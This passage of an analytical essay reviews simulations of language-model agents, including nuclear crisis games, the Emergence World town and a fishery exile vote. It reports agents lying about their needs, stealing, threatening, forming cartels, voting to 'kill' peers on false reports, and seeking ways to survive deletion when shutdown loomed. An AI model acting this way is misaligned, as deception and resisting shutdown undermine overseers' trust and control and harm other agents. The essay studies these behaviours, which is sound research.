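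Bhandary and colleagues then let agents announce their next attack. The environment ran out in 7% of runs instead of 40%, but the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. Adding a record of whether each neighbour had told the truth about its plans raised survival by six or seven percentage points but barely changed the number of attacks. Although each condition had few runs and the agents wrongly believed they could restore the environment, the experiment illustrates that a reputation system restrains only the behaviour it records. An agent that announced every attack and carried it out would have had a perfect reputation.

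### Simulated nuclear crises

The agents in donor games can do little lasting damage. In *AI Arms and Influence*, by contrast, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally, an accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

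At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. There were only three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Claude often threatened an all-out attack but never launched one. The models therefore seemed to treat total destruction differently from other uses of nuclear weapons, but they were willing to come very close to it, which leaves little room for error. Similarly, an AI agent that regularly locked out its rivals but never meant to delete them could still destroy one by mistake if it damaged the only backup.

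After one side made a nuclear threat or took another nuclear-level action, the other reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. No model made a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 showed much less restraint in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17% of its games without a deadline. Against other models, it won six of the eight games with a deadline and none of the four without one. The loss of restraint resembles the way restraint unravels in a repeated game with a known last round. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

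Payne's games also suggest that peace between copies of a model may not extend to other models. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the conflict went beyond the tactical threshold and GPT-5.2 lost. Copies don't always make peace with each other, though, and in another scenario a game between two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn.

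The models were playing fictional leaders and lost nothing when a state was destroyed, so the games are weak evidence about how AI agents would treat each other. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that looming defeat could overcome this reluctance. He also considers whether the models were ready to use tactical weapons because Cold War writing treated such weapons as usable, or because the models lack the fear that people feel. The games cannot distinguish between these possible causes.

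### Three explanations of restraint

An agent may leave a rival alone because it has worked out that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Its developer may also have trained it not to harm others, in which case it might refrain even from a profitable attack. Or it may be imitating human writing, in which decent colleagues rarely destroy each other. Each explanation predicts that a different change would end the restraint.

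| Explanation | What should change the behaviour | Suggestive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated incentive | Payoffs, the chance of discovery or a known end | Reasoning models cooperated in the donor game only when it could pay |
| Trained disposition | Adding or removing a particular kind of training | Claude's aggressive business tactics disappeared when Anthropic removed some of its training |
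| Imitation of human text | Wording that leaves the payoffs unchanged | GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game |

The business tactics come from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which AI agents compete. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals there. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Developers could study restraint in the same way, by repeating the turf war with versions of a model that differ in only one part of their training. Outsiders usually can't run such comparisons. A reader who discussed the Anthropic study on LessWrong could not tell whether Mythos 5's truces had emerged unprompted or whether Anthropic had trained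 it to cooperate.

To test whether an agent spares others only because it gains by doing so, researchers could change the payoffs and keep the wording almost the same. Suppose each agent on a server earns 3 a day as long as none deletes another. In one version, an agent that deletes the others earns 2 a day from then on, and in another it earns 4. A patient agent that calculates its gains and faces no other risk should spare the others in the first version and delete them in the second. An agent with a strong trained disposition against deleting others should spare them in both. Varying whether anyone could discover the deletion would show whether the agent was protecting its reputation. *CoopEval* (2026) similarly compares how models behave in social dilemmas under different arrangements that can reward cooperation, such as repetition, reputation and contracts.

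Imitation is harder to isolate because changing the wording can also change what an agent believes or wants. GPT-4o may have attacked less in the game version because the word "game" prompted it to imitate a different kind of story, or because it concluded that nobody's survival was at stake. Rehm's notes about duty and self-interest changed what agents were supposed to care about as well as the wording. A cleaner test would describe the same rules and consequences in invented terms, for example by replacing "kill Agent 3" with "apply operation K to unit 3". If agents stopped showing restraint even though they could correctly state what operation K did, their restraint would seem to depend on familiar language.

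That result would also fit a trained disposition that only familiar descriptions trigger. To check this, researchers could repeat the test on a version of the model from before its developer trained it to behave in particular ways. That version would have learned mainly from text, so any restraint it showed would probably come from text too. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) notes that experiments on gossip rely on social reasoning that language models already have, and examines whether agents without it can discover cooperation from payoffs alone. If such agents also learned to spare each other, restraint would not require imitation, although imitation might still explain why language models show it.

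Vallinder and Hughes warn that some games may be over-represented in a model's training data. The reasoning models that followed the theory so closely may have worked out the donor game, or they may have recognised it and given the textbook answer. Researchers could test this with a story that resembles a prisoner's dilemma but whose payoffs make cooperation the better choice in every round. An agent that still defected would probably be repeating what it had read.

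The explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for whether a norm could last. Calculated restraint needs no outside enforcer, but it ends when an agent finds a profitable attack that nobody will discover. A trained disposition may withstand that temptation, but it lasts only if developers preserve it in every new version. Restraint that comes from imitation could change whenever an owner or a rival agent adds a sentence to the instructions. Experiments that last a few hours or a few dozen rounds are usually too short for these changes to accumulate, although the norm in Chassang's farming simulation was already fading within 100 rounds. Longer simulations, such as Emergence World, can show more of this process.

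## Long-running societies of language-model agents

Emergence World is a simulated town that the startup Emergence AI built to study how language-model agents behave together over weeks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report on five copies of the town, called worlds, each with ten agents and lasting 15 days. In four of the worlds, all ten agents ran on the same model, a different one in each world. The fifth world mixed the four models. The worlds otherwise started out the same, with the same agent roles and the same rules against theft, violence and arson.

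An agent dies when its energy reaches zero. It needs credits to recharge, and it earns them in regular contests where the agents vote on whose recent work deserves a grant. Agents can also vote to remove an agent, and a separate AI administrator carries out the removal if at least 70% agree. No tool lets an agent kill another directly. Arson closes a building for four hours, and theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten. Theft is probably more dangerous than arson, because an agent without credits can't recharge.

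The agents' instructions contained the rules, but the software didn't stop agents from breaking them. The instructions were also contradictory. They listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, but also classed physical violence as a crime. The conflict mediator's instructions were to provoke conflict, and the intelligence specialist's were to take what it could. The crime counts therefore partly measure how each model handled these contradictions.

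### Crimes and survivors

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's announcement of the study, gives the crime counts that press reports repeated.

| World | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
| All four models | 3 | 352 |

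The company ran each world several times and found similar overall outcomes, but these figures come from one run of each.

No agents died in the Gemini world, which had the most crimes, yet a world with almost no crime died out. This may be partly because the agents committed different kinds of crime. Verdict reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts in the Gemini world, which leaves 65 of its 683 crimes. These were presumably thefts, at about four a day. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report, counts 71 thefts among the Grok world's 183 crimes, or about 18 a day. The Gemini agents fought often but probably left each other enough credits to recharge.

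The Gemini agents' survival is not evidence of a non-destruction norm, because they had no easy way to destroy each other. One agent could kill another only by robbing it until it starved or by gathering enough votes to remove it. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but that isn't evidence of a norm either. Emergence AI reports that these agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive, so they may have been too passive to attack anyone, whatever they thought of the rules.

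The Claude world comes closest to a norm against destroying other agents, with no crimes and no deaths. However, its agents cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals, and nobody knows whether they would also have approved a proposal to remove another agent.

Claude agents also lied about being close to death. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' pleas for help against credit records and found 18 cases in the Claude world, more than in any other, where an agent claimed to have nothing while holding unspent credits. Such lies can be deadly even if nobody attacks. If an agent loses 1 unit of payoff by rescuing a neighbour and gains 5 when this saves the neighbour's life, a rescue is worthwhile only if the plea has at least a 20% chance of being true. When more than four in five pleas are false, an honest agent may starve because nobody believes it.

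### Two counts of the mixed world's crimes

Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of the mixed world's crimes by agent adds up to 237, not the 352 in the announcement. The two counts may define crime differently, though this explanation doesn't fit well. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the project's public repository, counts intimidation as a crime, while the paper's definition covers only punches, thefts and arson. Yet the 237 seems to include at least one threat, because it counts three crimes by an agent called Kade, which the paper elsewhere lists as one threat and two thefts. The paper also gives two totals for arson by an agent called Flora, 28 and 56.

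A third figure, 600, comes from a language model that classified every action in the logs. This figure also includes deception, failed attempts and agents' later mentions of their crimes, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

Whichever count is right, Flora and Mira, two agents running on Gemini, committed most of the crimes. They committed 216 of the 237 in the smaller count. Even if other agents committed all 115 additional crimes in the larger count, Flora and Mira would still account for 61% of that total.

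Crime in the mixed world eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that this might reflect the group developing restraint. But Emergence AI reports that it happened when seven of the ten agents had died, which had cut the number of pairs that could fight from 45 to three. Mira was also among the dead, so crime would probably have fallen even if the survivors had become no more restrained.

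### How the agents died

The Grok agents probably starved. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that they spent all their time hurting each other instead of earning energy. Tyl (2026), in *Five Worlds, Five Fates*, reports 35 votes in total on ten proposals in that world, too few for voting to explain all the deaths. The Grok agents died sooner than the passive GPT-5-mini agents, which did little to keep themselves alive but lasted up to a week. Theft may explain why the Grok agents died sooner.

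The Grok agents may have destroyed one another without any of them having to choose to kill. The victim of each theft could have recovered if it had earned or received more credits in time. In that case, a norm that forbade only deletion would not have protected them. On a shared server, a protective norm would similarly have to forbid taking processor time from an agent whose owner will delete it if it falls behind.

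The causes of the deaths in the mixed world are harder to trace. Stansberry Research's *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death* reports that a change in economic policy on the fourth day left three agents without energy, and that Mira called the deaths a "successful purge". The source is an investment newsletter that gets the number of agents per model wrong, so its account should be read with caution. If the agents voted for the policy themselves, their vote killed three of them, even though the policy may not have mentioned removing anyone.

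Mira died later, after casting the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Tyl places the episode in the Gemini world, but no agent died there. The causes of the other three deaths, including Flora's, are unclear.

The two agents running on Claude, Kade and Lovely, were probably among the three survivors. They published a letter to a possible newcomer, explaining that a fourth member would help the group withstand failures. The group approved the newcomer, but it never appeared. The survivors apparently saw a benefit in having more agents around, as McFadzean's conjecture predicts, although by then most of their neighbours were dead.

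### What difference the neighbours made

Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% when they lived in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding majority restrained them. An agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, a general effect they call normative drift.

The three Grok agents in the mixed world committed ten violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the Grok world's rate. But one of them, Blackbox, committed nine of the ten, so the result depends on how three agents behaved in a single run. They also filled only three of the ten roles. The conflict mediator, whose instructions called for confrontation, ran on Grok in the Grok world and on Gemini in the mixed one. Role alone can't explain the differences in violation rates, since the risk researcher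 broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. Still, a fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both worlds.

The Grok agents may also have had less to retaliate against. On the first day in the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. Suppose each attack has a 90% chance of provoking another. An unprovoked attack then starts a chain of ten attacks on average, counting the first. Among neighbours that never hit back, the chain would end after the first attack, so violence would fall by 90% even if the Grok agents started fights as often as before and no norm influenced them.

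Researchers could separate these explanations by giving Grok agents two kinds of peaceful neighbour. One kind would object to violence without retaliating, and the other would ignore it. If a norm restrains the Grok agents, they should be less violent among neighbours that object. If peaceful neighbours merely provoke them less, both kinds should have the same effect.

Akkil and colleagues describe the mixed world's majority as "low-violation" in one passage and "high-violation" in another. Most of its agents rarely broke the rules, but the two Gemini agents did so repeatedly. Their violation rate fell only from 5.3% to 4.2%, even though they lived among the same law-abiding agents that supposedly restrained Grok.

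Claude agents moved slightly in the other direction. Emergence AI describes them as adopting intimidation and theft in the mixed world after remaining peaceful on their own. The evidence is that Kade, one of the two Claude agents, committed three crimes in 4,122 actions. Lovely, the other, committed none. All three crimes were against Flora, which had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. This looks more like one agent punishing an arsonist than two agents learning to commit crimes. It also shows a risk of enforcement, because Kade broke the rules to punish Flora.

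### A death sentence based on a false report

Emergence AI released results from a second experiment, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven worlds that ran for 16 days. This time the researchers introduced unexpected events such as phishing attacks and misinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a member of their group. When agents believed that humans might shut down the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

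Requiring many votes protects an accused agent only if the voters judge the evidence independently. Suppose ten agents live in a world like the first one, so that seven of the accused agent's nine neighbours must vote against it. If each neighbour independently has a 20% chance of believing a false accusation, the chance that at least seven believe it is about 1 in 3,200. If all nine read the same message and judge it the same way, as copies of one model easily could, the chance is 20%.

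The number of allies an accused agent needs to block its removal also depends on the size of the group. With a 70% threshold, it needs three allies in a group of ten and one in a group of four. In a group of three it needs none, because 70% rounds up to all three votes, including its own.

### Removing one agent to feed the others

In Emergence World, most deaths occurred while the group had other ways to keep the agents alive. The group has less choice in the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, where the lake can eventually feed only four of the five agents. Even so, the agents usually voted against exiling a named member.

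Waiting can increase the number of agents that must be removed. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, which eventually falls to 56. Suppose the lake holds 56 fish and nobody has savings. Five agents need 35 fish a round, but the lake can replace only 28.

| Rounds with five agents fishing | Fish in the lake afterwards | Agents the lake can keep feeding | Agents that must go |
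|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 4 |

Rehm's runs are consistent with this arithmetic. When the first removal came in the first three rounds, all seven runs reached the end without anyone starving, compared with one of the six runs in which it came much later. The numbers are small, and Rehm warns that groups able to pass laws early may have been healthier anyway. When one agent could pass laws alone, every exile law passed but only six of 40 runs succeeded, so blocked votes were not the only problem.

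Agents' own interests also affected their votes. They often proposed rules that removed whoever met some condition, and a preview then showed who that would be. In seven of the eight models, agents were more likely to support their own rule when the preview named another agent. One version of Qwen voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would remove another agent and 3% of the time when they would remove the agent that proposed them.

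### When removal enforces the norm and when it breaks it

Removing an agent enforces a norm against destruction if that agent has destroyed another, or is about to, and nothing milder would stop it. If it has not destroyed another agent and is not about to, removing it breaks the norm, even if the others vote for the removal and benefit from it. Three agents that vote to delete a fourth for its processor time have done the same thing as a coalition that eliminates a weaker rival.

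By that standard, exile in the fishery usually breaches the norm, although it may save four lives. Voters seemed to recognise a distinction like this. Their support for exile fell sharply when it required proof of a violation, as one would expect if they thought the agent had done nothing wrong. But removing an agent that kept exceeding its catch limit while others starved, much like a thief in the Grok world, could count as enforcement if fines and tighter limits had failed.

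Scarcity also exposes a gap in McFadzean's rule, which permits an agent to destroy another if it would otherwise be irreversibly lost itself. In a failing fishery, all five agents could claim that exception against any of the others. Because the rule doesn't specify which one should die, each would have a reason to attack first.

McFadzean's other exception, for consent, would seem to cover Mira's removal. Without it, removal for arson alone would have meant destroying an agent for a lesser harm, since arson in Emergence World did only temporary damage. But consent may be easy to induce. A short note about duty to the community was enough to make most of Rehm's agents vote for their own removal, so anyone who could add a sentence to an agent's instructions could probably get it to consent.

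The five agents could instead agree to draw lots before the shortage began. Each would then have an 80% chance of surviving, and none could write the rule to spare itself. But the loser would have every reason to resist, which is the problem Powell identified with settling a war by lottery. In both simulations the loser cannot resist, because the agents only choose whom to remove and the platform carries out the decision. If agents on a server had to carry it out themselves, a proposal to delete one of them would give that agent a warning and a reason to strike first.

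When a server is crowded, AI agents can usually suspend one of their number instead of deleting it, an option that starving people lack. A suspended agent is saved and uses no processor time. A group could therefore permit suspension by vote and forbid deletion. If the vote rested on a false report, the others could restart the agent once they learned the truth. The suspended agent would still depend on someone to keep its copy safe and restart it, and its neighbours would lose the processor time it had freed.
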